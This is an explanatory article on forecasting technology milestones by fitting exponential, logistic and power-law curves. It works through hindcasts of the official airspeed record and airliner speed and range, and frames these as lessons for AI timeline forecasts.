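# Can growth curves forecast technology milestones? Evidence from aircraft performance and what it means for AI timelines

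## How does fitting a curve turn past performance into a milestone date?

Technology forecasters estimate what machines and techniques will be able to do, and when. Governments and companies use these estimates to decide what to research and build. Some forecasters ask experts. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation (an American research institute) proposed in the 1950s to forecast the effect of technology on warfare, a panel gives its opinions by questionnaire and works towards a consensus. Other forecasters fit a curve to a technology's past performance figures and extend it beyond the last figure. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) calls this trend extrapolation and reviews its use for fighter jets, airliners, tanks, computer chips and quantum computers. Forecasters now fit the same kinds of curves to measures of artificial intelligence.

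A performance measure is a number that tracks how good a technology is, such as an aircraft's top speed or range, or the length of task that an AI model can complete. A milestone is a specified level of that measure, and the forecaster wants to know when any example of the technology will first reach it. The data therefore usually come from the frontier, which is the best performance anyone has achieved up to each date.

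A forecaster can test the method with a hindcast, which means making a forecast using only data from before a chosen past date, then comparing it with what happened. The forecaster can check whether the curve passes close to the figures used to fit it, whether it passes close to later figures, and whether it crosses the milestone in the right year. Success on one of these checks does not guarantee success on the others, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

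### Three curves and their milestone dates

The exponential curve has the formula

y = y0·e^(gt)

where y is performance, t is time in years, y0 is performance at time zero, e is the constant 2.718..., and g is the growth rate. Performance rises by the same percentage every year, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Engineers often call this Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, who noticed in 1965 that the number of components on the most advanced chips had roughly doubled each year since 1959. To date a milestone M, put M in place of y and solve for t:

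t = ln(M/y0) / g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Only the ratio of the milestone to today's level matters, together with the growth rate.

The logistic curve, or Pearl curve, is S-shaped:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−m)))

K is the ceiling, the level that the curve approaches and never passes. The date m is the inflection point, when performance stands at half the ceiling and the curve stops steepening. The constant r is the growth rate in the early years, when the ceiling is still far away. At any later point the percentage growth is r(1 − y/K), so it shrinks towards zero as y nears K. Pierre François Verhulst devised the formula in the 1830s to describe populations that run short of food or space. The milestone date is

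t = m + (1/r)·ln(M/(K−M))

If M is greater than K, the formula gives no date, because it requires the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined in the real numbers.

The power-law curve is

y = a(t−t0)^b

where t0 is the date from which the forecaster counts, a is performance one year after t0, and b is a fixed exponent. Percentage growth at any moment is b/(t−t0). It falls as the years add up, but there is no ceiling, so every milestone has a date:

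t = t0 + (M/a)^(1/b)

The starting date t0 needs more care than it seems to. With an exponential, shifting the zero of the calendar changes y0 and leaves the curve where it was. With a power law, a different t0 is a different curve. Should the clock for aircraft start with the Wright brothers in 1903, or with the first jet? Somebody has to choose, or else estimate t0 from the data along with a and b. (Confusingly, "power law" can also mean progress against cumulative production, the number of units made so far, in which case dating a milestone also requires a forecast of production.)

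Fitting a curve means choosing its constants so that it passes as close as possible to the data, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data points.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a performance measure stands at 100 today and is growing 7% a year, and the milestone is 400. All the curves below share today's level and growth rate and differ only in how they grow after today.

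For the exponential, g is 0.07:

t = ln(400/100) / 0.07 = 1.386 / 0.07 = 19.8 years

As a check, growth at this rate doubles performance every 9.9 years, and 400 is two doublings away. (Strictly, g is a continuous rate. If the 7% compounds once a year, the result is 20.5 years.)

For a power law whose clock started 20 years ago, t0 is −20. Growth today is b/20, which has to equal 0.07, so b is 1.4. Performance today is a × 20^1.4 = 100, so a is 1.51. Then

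t = −20 + (400/1.51)^(1/1.4) = −20 + 53.8 = 33.8 years

For a logistic with a ceiling of 450, growth today is r(1 − 100/450), and setting that to 0.07 gives r = 0.09. The inflection point follows from today's level: m = ln(350/100) / 0.09 = 13.9 years from now. So

t = 13.9 + ln(400/50) / 0.09 = 13.9 + 23.1 = 37.0 years

With a ceiling of 350, performance never gets to 400 at all.

These dates also depend heavily on the constants that are hardest to estimate. With today's level and growth unchanged, the wait becomes 62 years if the power law's clock starts 10 years ago instead of 20, and 26 years if it starts 40 years ago. Early data give little indication of where the logistic's ceiling is. Raising it to 1,000 puts the milestone 23 years away, close to the exponential date, while lowering it to 410 makes the wait 52 years.

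The curves are almost the same in the near term. Five years from now, the exponential reaches 142, the power law 137, and the two logistics 139 and 138. A forecaster who waited five years to see which curve was right would have to detect differences of less than 4% in noisy data.

### How an error in the growth rate becomes an error in the date

Nobody knows the growth rate exactly. In the exponential formula, the waiting time is a fixed number divided by g, so a percentage error in g causes about the same percentage error in the waiting time, in the opposite direction. At 7% growth a year, the wait for 400 is 19.8 years. If growth is really 6%, the wait is 23.1 years, and the milestone arrives 3.3 years later than forecast. If growth is really 8%, the wait is 17.3 years, and the milestone arrives only 2.5 years early. Both errors grow with the distance to the milestone, and they double for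 a milestone of 1,600, which is four doublings away instead of two.

The power law is more sensitive to the current growth rate. If time is still measured from 20 years ago, the milestone is 43.5 years away at 6% growth today and 27.6 years away at 8%. The logistic with a ceiling of 450 gives 43.2 and 32.4 years, respectively.

Even a perfect estimate of the growth rate leaves some uncertainty, because progress is irregular. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, separate the two causes of error. They studied the costs of technologies, treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks stay in the series instead of cancelling out. The same algebra applies to a performance measure that rises. For a forecast τ years ahead,

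error = τ × (true growth rate − estimated growth rate) + the sum of the shocks in those τ years

with the error in logarithmic units, where 0.05 is roughly 5%. If the forecaster estimated the growth rate from N yearly changes, the expected squared error is proportional to τ + τ²/N. (Farmer and Lafond also include a correction for not knowing the typical size of the shocks.) The τ comes from the accumulating shocks, and the τ²/N comes from the misjudged growth rate. They are equal when the forecast looks as many years ahead as there are yearly changes behind it. Beyond that point, the misjudged growth rate is the bigger problem.

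For the invented measure, suppose the 7% growth rate was estimated from 20 yearly changes, and the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Over a 20-year forecast, the shocks add up to a typical error of 0.05 × √20 = 0.22, and the error from misjudging the growth rate has the same typical size. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.32 here. Dividing by growth of 0.07 a year gives an error of about four and a half years either way. With only five yearly changes, the error is about seven years. Both figures assume that the exponential is the right curve.

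Because the last step divides by the growth rate, a forecast can be close on performance but far off on the date. A shortfall in performance delays the milestone only slightly when the measure is rising fast, but by a long time when it is nearly flat. The table shows the effect of performance staying 5% below each curve.

| Curve | Years until 400 | Growth rate at that moment | Delay from a 5% shortfall |
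|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 19.8 | 7% a year | 0.7 years |
| Power law, clock started 20 years ago | 33.8 | 2.6% a year | 2.0 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 450 | 37.0 | 1.0% a year | 6.6 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 350 | never | none | none |

So two forecasts can be equally accurate about performance and differ ninefold in how badly they miss the date.

### Scoring the fit, the prediction and the date

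The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. An R² of 1 means that the curve passes through every point, and 0 means that it does no better than a flat line at the average. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos point out in *Forecasting: Principles and Practice* that a model with enough adjustable constants can always fit perfectly, and that a good fit need not mean a good forecast. In the third edition, they relate the number of air passengers in Australia to rice production in Guinea and get an R² of 0.958, though the two are connected only in that both rose over time. Most technologies also improve over time, so almost any rising curve will fit them with a fairly high R². Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, tells forecasters not to use R², and not to choose a time-series model by how well it fits the data used to build it.

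To test a prediction, the forecaster sets aside some data before fitting, normally the most recent, and uses it only for scoring. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos say that this hold-out data is typically about 20% of the total, and that it should ideally cover a period at least as long as the furthest forecast. That is hard to achieve for a milestone 20 years away, because it requires 20 years of hold-out data in addition to the years used for fitting. Many published forecasts don't include this test. Tsai and colleagues read 327 articles in full and kept 25. They required a hold-out sample, an error measure, and a clear account of methods and data.

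A common error measure is the mean absolute error, the average size of the misses regardless of direction. It has the same units as the quantity being forecast, so for dates it is in years. In one study in the review by Tsai and colleagues, a regression fitted to 27 battle tanks from 1941 to 1978 gave estimates of the release years of 11 later tanks, with a mean absolute error of 3.3 years.

A curve that fits the data better and forecasts performance more accurately can still do worse at forecasting a date. In *Technology Evolution Prediction Using Lotka–Volterra Equations* (2018), Zhang, McAdams and colleagues multiplied airliners' passenger capacity, speed and range into a single performance measure. Fitted to all their data from 1960 to 2010, the logistic had an R² of 0.94 and the exponential 0.73. They then refitted both curves using only the years up to 1998 and compared them with the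 Airbus A380, which they date to 2005. The logistic, which had levelled off around 1985, was 22% too low, and the exponential was 122% too high. If the A380's performance is the milestone, the exponential reaches it years before 2005, while the logistic never reaches it. The logistic is therefore arguably the worse forecast of when such an airliner would appear, despite its much smaller error in performance.

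The result of a single hold-out test may be luck, so forecasters repeat the test from many past dates. Farmer and Lafond fitted their model to the five most recent yearly changes, forecast every later year for which they had data, then moved forward a year and started again. Across 53 technologies, this produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less. The total somewhat overstates the evidence. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) notes that with this procedure the errors for a single technology are not independent, because one unusual year affects many overlapping forecasts.

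A hindcast can also use information that was unavailable at the forecast date. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole series. A forecaster at the earlier date could not have known which ones to drop. They report that their basic results changed little when they varied what they included. The 2017 study of experience curves treats future cumulative production as already known, which is reasonable for comparing formulas but makes them look more accurate than they would be in practical forecasting.

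The size of an error is also hard to judge without a comparison. Armstrong recommends testing a method against reasonable alternatives, including the simplest forecast, that nothing will change. He cites a study of 98 annual series of consumer-product sales in which the no-change forecast did as well as any of five other extrapolation methods. A no-change forecast can't date a milestone, because it implies that the milestone never comes, so the natural comparison is with another curve.

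Milestone dates are also awkward to score because a milestone happens only once, while a performance forecast can be checked every year. A hindcast that puts the milestone after the end of the data has no outcome to be checked against yet, and a curve that never reaches the milestone gives no date to average. If the forecaster leaves these cases out without saying so, the mean absolute error covers only milestones that both the curve and the technology reached, which makes the method look more accurate than it is.

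## How did aircraft speed and range develop, and why did speed stop rising?

The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), which sets the rules for aviation records, recognised its first airspeed record in 1906. The records since then are unusually good data for forecasters because they track one performance measure at the frontier, with exact dates. They also include the end of the trend, since nobody has beaten the 1976 record.

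### The official speed record

| Date | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1903 | Wright Flyer (unofficial) | Piston | about 31 |
| November 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston | 26 |
| September 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston | 127 |
| November 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | Piston | 267 |
| October 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 seaplane | Piston | 441 |
| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 469 |
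| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 606 |
| August 1955 | North American F-100C | Jet | 822 |
| March 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,132 |
| May 1958 | Lockheed YF-104A | Jet | 1,404 |
| July 1962 | Mikoyan-Gurevich Ye-166 | Jet | 1,666 |
| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 2,070 |
| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 2,193 |

The 1903 speed is the Wright brothers' own estimate. The Flyer covered the ground at only 7 mph because it was flying into a gusty wind. The FAI's register lists the three landmark jets' records under their pilots' names. *Peter Twiss (GBR)* gives 1,822 km/h for the Delta 2, *R.L. Stephens (USA)* gives 3,331.5 km/h for the YF-12A, and *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)* gives 3,529.6 km/h for the SR-71.

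AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, calculated growth rates from the official speed records in *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020). The record rose by an average of 16 mph a year up to the F-100C's record in August 1955, the last before the Delta 2, and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. The second average includes the Delta 2's own jump. Counting from the Delta 2's record, the average is 103 mph a year.

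The same history looks different in percentages (continuous rates, like g in the exponential formula).

| Period | Average rise, mph a year | Average rise, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1906–1923 | 14 | 13.8 |
| 1923–1955 | 17 | 3.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 129 | 9.5 |
| 1965–1976 | 11 | 0.5 |

The decade after 1955 is far out of line with everything before it when progress is measured in mph, but in percentage terms progress was faster before 1923. The choice of measure also affects how large the Delta 2's jump seems. Flight's *Speed Record* (1956), a magazine report from the week after the flight, reports that the aircraft beat the old record by 310 mph, or 37%. AI Impacts treats the earlier trend as a straight line in mph and counts the jump as a discontinuity of 19 years. At the 1923–1955 growth rate of 3.5% a year, a 37% rise equals about nine years of progress.

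The official series leaves out some of the fastest flights. Chuck Yeager reached 891 mph in the Bell X-1 in November 1947, nearly eight years before the official record passed 822 mph. Guinness World Records' *1956* explains that the FAI did not accept his first supersonic flight, a few weeks earlier, because the X-1 had a rocket engine and was dropped from a bomber in the air. Other flights were kept secret, including one in October 1941 in which a German rocket aircraft reached 624 mph, a speed the official record did not pass until August 1947.

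The date of the last point in the series is also misleading. The FAI's *Eldon Joersz* (2016) says that the SR-71 was in service from 1966, ten years before it set the record. The 1976 date mostly reflects when the US Air Force chose to make the attempt. The YF-12A was the SR-71's forerunner, so the last two records belong to one family of aircraft. The official speed record had more or less stopped rising by the mid-1960s.

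### Airliner speed and range

Airliners had one large increase in speed, when jets replaced propellers. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Boeing 707* reports an increase from 350 mph to 590 mph. Pan American flew the first commercial 707 service in October 1958, from New York to Paris, and had to stop for fuel at Gander, Newfoundland.

Boeing gives a range of 3,000 miles for that first model. Figures for the later 707-320B come from an aircraft-history page, *Boeing 707*. Those for the early 747 come from Noland's *Passenger Planes*, and those for the 747-400 from an archived encyclopedia article, *Boeing 747*. The speeds for Concorde and for modern airliners generally come from Mark Drela, a professor of aeronautics, in MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* (2009).

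| Airliner and first year in service | Cruising speed (mph) | Range (miles) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 707-120, 1958 | 600 | 3,000 | Boeing |
| Boeing 707-320B, 1962 | 607 | 6,160 | *Boeing 707* |
| Boeing 747-100, 1970 | 640 | 6,000 | Noland |
| Concorde, 1976 | about 1,340 | at least 3,600 (Paris to New York) | MIT School of Engineering, for speed |
| Boeing 747-400, 1989 | up to 570 | 8,350 | *Boeing 747* |
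| Boeing 777-200ER, 1997 | 552–587 (typical of modern airliners) | over 8,000 | MIT School of Engineering, for speed |

Small differences in this table mean little, because "cruising speed" can be a normal or a maximum figure. The 640 mph for the first 747 is probably closer to a maximum. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, lists a 747 with a normal cruise of 875 km/h (544 mph) and a maximum cruise of 982 km/h (610 mph). Range depends on the load, and the same listing gives 10,695 km (about 6,650 miles) with maximum payload, compared with 8,350 miles in the table. These differences in definition are too small to explain the main pattern, which is that, leaving Concorde aside, speed stayed where it was for forty years while range nearly tripled.

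### Families of scaled designs

Improvements in different airliners are related because manufacturers stretch and shrink designs that already work. In *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)*, Frenken and Leydesdorff (2000) studied this in 143 passenger aircraft. They recorded three characteristics that manufacturers set directly (engine power, wingspan and fuselage length) and three that matter to airlines (take-off weight, speed and range).

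Six numbers give thirty ratios, such as range divided by speed. Frenken and Leydesdorff divided each ratio by the sum of all thirty, so that the results add up to 1, and compared an earlier design p with a later design q by the formula

I(q|p) = Σ q_i·log2(q_i/p_i)

If the later design multiplies all six characteristics by the same factor, the ratios don't change and I is zero. The more the proportions differ, the larger I becomes. They then took sequences of three designs, A, B and C. If the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to less than the direct distance from A to C, they call B a critical transition, meaning a design that set a new direction.

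The Douglas DC-3, a propeller airliner of 1936, passed this test against every American predecessor tested, with the DC-4 as its successor. The Boeing 707 passed against all seven of its predecessors. Within each family there were few such breaks. Douglas made the DC-4 larger than the DC-3 and the DC-5 smaller, gave the DC-6 a pressurised cabin so that it could fly higher and faster, and built the DC-7 for long range. Range grew faster than speed even before the jets. Between the DC-3 and the DC-7 of 1956, speed doubled, while range and take-off weight grew fivefold.

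Rival manufacturers were slow to follow the 707, and the industry took about thirty years to converge on a common pattern, the twin-engine airliner. Concorde and the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 count as failures in the study because they differed sharply from earlier aircraft and later manufacturers did not copy them.

The measure is much better at detecting changes in size and shape than changes in speed. Its result depends on the units, and with kilograms and metres the ratios with large values dominate. For the DC-3, two ratios, take-off weight to wingspan and take-off weight to fuselage length, make up 74% of the total. The ten ratios that involve speed together make up less than 6%. The study is good evidence that airliners come in families, but it can't show when speed stopped improving.

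### Why range kept growing and speed did not

A standard formula in aeronautics, the Breguet range equation, separates the sources of range:

range = (V/c) × (L/D) × ln(W0/W1)

V is speed, c is the weight of fuel the engines burn per hour for each unit of thrust, L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, and W0 and W1 are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise. A manufacturer can extend range without raising speed by using more efficient engines, better wings or more fuel. Higher speed also extends range, but only while c and L/D hold steady, and both get worse near the speed of sound.

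Engines explain much of how speed and range developed. A propeller loses efficiency as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and Frenken and Leydesdorff add that engineers expected vibration and heat to rise steeply. Jet engines removed that obstacle. The first 707s had turbojets, which send all their air through the core of the engine. Frenken and Leydesdorff call the 707 of 1957 a turbofan, but Boeing lists turbojets. In a turbofan, a large fan at the front pushes some of the air around the core. This produces the same thrust by moving more air at a lower speed, which uses less fuel. The turbofan 707-320B had twice the range of the first 707 at almost the same speed, but it was also 35% heavier, so the engines don't explain the whole increase in range.

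Later turbofans send even more of their air around the core, up to 93% in the newest engines that Drela describes for MIT School of Engineering. The intakes of these engines are nearly 10 feet across, more than twice the width of older ones. The engines are most efficient at lower speeds, so manufacturers build somewhat slower aircraft around them. Engine technology was still improving, but in a way that made high speed less attractive.

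Drag also favors slower flight. As an aircraft nears the speed of sound, about 660 mph at cruising height, the air flowing over its wings reaches that speed before the aircraft does. Shock waves form and drag climbs steeply. Swept-back wings delay this, but Drela points out that an aircraft with less sweep can be smaller, lighter and cheaper. The 707's wings had 35 degrees of sweep, and the 777's have 31.6.

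Flying faster uses more fuel, even well below the speed of sound. According to Slate, drag rises roughly with the square of speed, so flying 10% faster means 21% more drag. This rule is only approximate, since a pilot can reduce drag by climbing into thinner air, and it understates the increase in drag close to the speed of sound.

At higher speeds, heat becomes a problem. Air that comes to a stop against the aircraft reaches a temperature of

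T × (1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. If the outside air is at −56 °C, this gives −25 °C for an airliner at Mach 0.85, 118 °C at Mach 2, and 417 °C at Mach 3.3. The last figure agrees well with the SR-71's record flight, on which, according to an FAI (2016) press release, the engine temperature approached 427 °C. Ordinary aluminium alloys lose much of their strength long before that, so a Mach 3 aircraft needs more expensive materials.

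### Concorde and the ban on sonic booms

Concorde showed that an airliner could fly at twice the speed of sound. The British and French governments developed it under a treaty. It first flew in 1969 and carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, mainly across the Atlantic. Fares were high and the market was small. Many countries banned supersonic flights over land because of the sonic boom, the loud bang people on the ground hear when the aircraft's shock waves reach them. Drela calls the boom "pretty much a show-stopper" for supersonic airliners.

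The United States has prohibited civil flight above Mach 1 without special permission since 1973. According to *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a proposed rule from the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency said in 1973 that it did not object to supersonic speed as such. It imposed the ban because researchers had been unable to identify an acceptable level of sonic boom and nobody could reliably monitor or control booms. In 1978 it added a rule against aircraft at sea sending booms onto the American coast on their way to or from US airports. The 2026 proposal would replace the ban with a noise limit, allowing supersonic flight over land if the boom's pressure at the surface does not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot.

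Airliners reached about 600 mph in 1958, fifteen years before the ban took effect, so the ban cannot explain why they first stopped getting faster. It does help explain why Concorde had so few routes and no successor, though fuel costs would have discouraged a successor anyway.

### Physical, economic and legal limits

Propeller aircraft come closest to showing a physical limit on speed. The piston-engine record was 469 mph in 1939, and in 2017 a heavily modified P-51 fighter flew at 532 mph, a gain of 13% in 78 years. But the limit applied only to propellers, and jets passed it within a few years.

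Aircraft have flown much faster than the official record of about 2,200 mph, so no comparable ceiling explains why the record stopped there. The X-15, a crewed rocket plane, reached 4,519 mph in 1967, and an uncrewed NASA aircraft with an air-breathing engine reached 6,755 mph in 2004. Drag and heat make each extra mile per hour more expensive, so further increases depend on someone being willing to pay for them. In the 1960s the US Air Force no longer was. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Lockheed YF-12A* says the aircraft performed well, but the programme to turn it into an interceptor ended in early 1968 because of high costs, the war in Southeast Asia and the lower priority of air defence.

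Physics determines how much it costs to fly an airliner faster, and airlines mostly choose cheaper seats over more speed. The first 707 carried up to 181 passengers, and the first 747 carried 374 to 490 at about the same speed. Longer range was worth paying for because it removed fuel stops and opened new routes. But demand for range is limited too, because an airliner that could fly about 12,400 miles, half the distance around the Earth, could reach any airport from any other.

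The distinction matters for forecasting because the legal and economic limits can change quickly. A government can lift a ban in a year, and fuel prices can rise or fall within months. The drag near the speed of sound will remain, though better designs can reduce it.

### How the choice of series changes the trend

"Aircraft speed" can refer to several series, which stopped rising at different times. The speed of ordinary airliners levelled off in 1958, and the official speed record in about 1965. Between May 1958 and July 1976, the official record rose 56%, while ordinary airliners gained almost nothing. If Concorde is included, the speed of the fastest airliner in service more than doubles in 1976, then falls back in 2003. A frontier defined as the best performance ever achieved would not show that fall.

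In a separate study of the fastest Atlantic crossings, AI Impacts recorded 288 knots for a Lockheed Constellation in 1945, 1,035 knots for Concorde in 1973 and 1,569 knots for the SR-71 in 1974. By this measure, speed seems to leap in the 1970s, when the official airspeed record was almost flat, but the SR-71 had already been in service for eight years when it made its crossing. AI Impacts suggests that few people were trying to break the Atlantic record in the age of flight, and notes that the fastest subsonic airliner crossing, in 1979, used an aircraft from 1965.

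The average speed of the whole fleet can keep rising after new aircraft stop getting faster, because airlines replace aircraft slowly. Suppose a quarter of airliners are jets flying at 590 mph and the rest are propeller aircraft flying at 350 mph, for an average of 410 mph. Once jets have replaced all the propeller aircraft, the average is 590 mph, a rise of 44%, even if no new airliner is faster than the first jet. Concorde would hardly affect this average because so few flew.

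Passengers care most about journey time, and journeys have become slower. Slate reported in 2011 that a flight from New York to Denver took 19 minutes longer than in 1983, and one from Washington to Miami 45 minutes longer than in 1973. Quartz's *Why does it still take six hours to fly across the US?* attributes slow journeys to time at the gate and crowded airports as well as slower, fuel-saving flight, so journey times are a poor guide to what aircraft can do.

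## Would fitted curves have predicted the aircraft milestones?

Fitted curves would have dated some aircraft milestones to within a year and missed others by decades. Curves fitted to the official airspeed record at several points in its history show both outcomes. Two records are enough to fit an exponential, or a power law with a chosen starting date, while a logistic needs three.

### Forecasting the speed record from 1939

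In April 1939 the record stood at 469 mph. Suppose a forecaster wants a logistic that passes through that record and those of November 1906 (26 mph) and November 1923 (267 mph). The logistic formula can be rearranged as

1/y = 1/K + C·e^(−rt)

where C is a constant. Only one ceiling K gives the same r between 1906 and 1923 as between 1923 and 1939. It is 494 mph, with r = 0.18.

This curve gives 441 mph for October 1934, which matches the record that month, a figure the forecaster did not use. Its ceiling was also a good forecast for piston engines, whose best speed 78 years later was 532 mph, only 8% above the ceiling. But the curve implied that no aircraft would ever reach 600 mph, and the Gloster Meteor, a jet, flew at 606 mph in November 1945.

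An exponential through the 1923 and 1939 records grows by 3.7% a year. It fits less well, giving 398 mph for October 1934, which is 10% too low. Yet it dates the Meteor's speed almost perfectly:

ln(606/469) / 0.0365 = 7.0 years

The forecast date is therefore April 1946, five months after the actual date. The calculation didn't account for jets, so the forecaster would have been right partly by luck, because a new kind of engine arrived just in time to sustain the old growth rate.

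### Forecasting from 1955

By August 1955 the speed record was 822 mph, and growth since 1923 had averaged 3.5% a year. An exponential curve with that growth rate reaches 1,132 mph in 1964, but the Fairey Delta 2 reached that speed in March 1956, seven months after the 822 mph record. The same curve reaches 2,070 mph in 1981, 16 years after the Lockheed YF-12A did. A straight line rising by 16 mph a year, the average that AI Impacts calculated for the period before the Delta 2, reaches 2,070 mph in 2033.

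A logistic curve fitted to the speed records of 1906, 1923 and August 1955 has a ceiling of 834 mph. The Delta 2 flew 36% faster than this ceiling. A forecaster would have had some warning in this case, because the curve gives about 700 mph for April 1939, when the record was 469 mph.

### Forecasting from 1965

The record went from 606 mph in 1945 to 1,132 in 1956 and 2,070 in 1965. An exponential through the first and last of these has a growth rate of

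g = ln(2070/606) / 20 = 1.228 / 20 = 0.0614

or 6.1% a year. Extending it 11 and 33 years past 1965 gives

1976: 2070 × e^(0.0614 × 11) = about 4,100 mph

1998: 2070 × e^(0.0614 × 33) = about 15,700 mph

The official record was 2,193 mph in both 1976 and 1998. The forecast for 1976 was 86% too high. The forecast for 1998 was about 24 times the speed of sound, or seven times the actual record.

For a power law whose clock starts with the Wright brothers in 1903, the two records come at 42 and 62 years:

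b = 1.228 / ln(62/42) = 3.154

1976: 2070 × (73/62)^3.154 = about 3,500 mph

1998: 2070 × (95/62)^3.154 = about 8,000 mph

Time could also be measured from 1939, when the first jet aircraft flew. The table compares these curves with a straight line through the same two records. None of them was fitted to the 1956 record, so it serves as a check.

| Curve through the 1945 and 1965 records | 1956 (actual 1,132 mph) | 1976 (actual 2,193 mph) | 1998 (actual 2,193 mph) | Year of 3,000 mph (not reached) |
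|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1,191 (5% too high) | 4,100 | 15,700 | 1971 |
| Power law, clock started 1903 | 1,262 (11% too high) | 3,500 | 8,000 | 1973 |
| Straight line | 1,411 (25% too high) | 2,900 | 4,500 | 1978 |
| Power law, clock started 1939 | 1,450 (28% too high) | 2,800 | 4,100 | 1979 |

Of these four curves, the ones that match the 1956 record more closely make worse forecasts. Growth in mph accelerated between 1945 and 1965, so the curve that steepens most fits best, but it also overshoots most once growth stops.

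Using more records does not improve the forecasts much. Ordinary least squares on the logarithms of the six jet records up to 1965 in the previous section's table gives growth of 6.5% a year, with an R² of 0.92. It forecasts 4,100 mph for 1976 and 16,500 mph for 1998. The choice of first jet does not matter either. *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (Lienhard, 1979) lists the Messerschmitt Me 262 at 585 mph in 1944, and an exponential from there to the YF-12A gives 4,000 mph for 1976 and 15,100 mph for 1998.

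The next table sets the exponential forecasts from 1939, 1955 and 1965 side by side.

| Milestone (mph) | Official record reached it | Forecast from 1939 | Forecast from 1955 | Forecast from 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 606 | 1945 | 1946 | | |
| 1,132 | 1956 | 1963 | 1964 | |
| 2,070 | 1965 | 1979 | 1981 | |
| 2,193 | 1976 | 1981 | 1983 | 1966 |
| 3,000 | not reached | 1990 | 1992 | 1971 |

The forecast from 1939 was five years late for 2,193 mph, while the forecast from 1965, made with 26 more years of data, was ten years early. That ranking depends on what counts as reaching the milestone. The SR-71 entered service in 1966 but did not set its record until 1976. If it could already fly that fast in 1966, the forecast from 1965 was right and the older forecasts were 15 and 17 years late. The official record has never come near 3,000 mph, so this ambiguity doesn't arise for that milestone.

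### Whether a logistic could have found the ceiling in 1965

No logistic curve with a finite ceiling passes through the record's values for 1945, 1956 and 1965, although a logistic seems the natural choice for a record that was about to level off. A logistic's percentage growth has to fall from the start, but the record's growth rose from an average of 5.7% a year between 1945 and 1956 to 6.7% between 1956 and 1965.

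The algebra still gives an answer, with K equal to about −3,050 mph. A negative K makes the logistic a curve whose percentage growth increases with speed, and this one reaches infinite speed in 1985. Counting the intervals in months rather than whole years moves that date to about 1993.

Curves fitted to other selections of records do have a ceiling. Each curve below uses only records from the previous section's table, ending with the YF-12A in May 1965.

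| Earlier records used | Ceiling (mph) | Year of 2,193 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Gloster Meteor (1945), Delta 2 (1956) | none | |
| Delta 2 (1956), Ye-166 (1962) | none | |
| F-100C (1955), Ye-166 (1962) | 3,820 | 1966 |
| Delta 2 (1956), YF-104A (1958) | 2,410 | 1967 |
| F-100C (1955), YF-104A (1958) | 2,130 | never |

A forecaster who used the F-100C and the YF-104A would have made a very accurate speed forecast, with a ceiling within 3% of 2,193 mph, a record that has now stood for fifty years. But starting the curve seven months later, with the Delta 2 instead of the F-100C, raises the ceiling by 280 mph, and replacing the YF-104A with the Ye-166 raises it by 1,690 mph. The data available in 1965 gave no reason to prefer one set of records over another. Even the best of these forecasts could not have dated the last milestone, because its ceiling is just below 2,193 mph and the curve never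 reaches that speed.

Fitting a logistic to all the records at once would avoid having to pick three, but the record would still have jumped by more than a third in one flight in 1956 and then risen unevenly. Whether growth seems to be slowing by 1965 depends largely on whether the fit treats that jump as part of the trend or as its starting point.

### Speed forecasts from the time

In May 1961 G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science-fiction writer, extrapolated vehicle speeds in an article called "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative". *PREDICTION*, a message to an internet mailing list (Sullivan, 1996), quotes the article's forecast that "manned vehicles will be able to achieve near-infinite speeds by 1982". Sullivan describes Stine's graph of speeds as superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate was itself rising.

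The curve with a negative K behaves the same way, reaching infinity in 1985 or 1993 using official aircraft records alone. Percentage growth in speed had been rising, and any formula that keeps it rising in proportion to speed will reach infinity on a particular date. Stine's date was therefore not the result of an arithmetic error.

Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, quotes more of the argument. Stine noticed that no known technology could do what the curve required and inferred that a major scientific breakthrough must come within twenty years. Another curve in the article showed that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the sun produces, so the energy supply looked adequate. Broderick objects that these curves joined four or five quite different histories. A curve through horses, trains, aircraft and rockets shows how fast people replaced one vehicle with another in the past.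 Extending it means assuming that another replacement will arrive on schedule, which would have been correct for aircraft in 1939.

Lienhard, a professor of mechanical engineering, fitted a more cautious curve to similar data. His formula is

Q/Q0 = n^((t−t0)/30)

where Q is the quality of a technology, Q0 is its quality at time t0, and n is the factor by which it improves in thirty years, which he took to be an engineer's productive working life. Powered flight, starting with the slow airships of the 19th century, came out at n = 10, or 7.7% a year. For land vehicles n was 1.86, or 2.1% a year, over two centuries.

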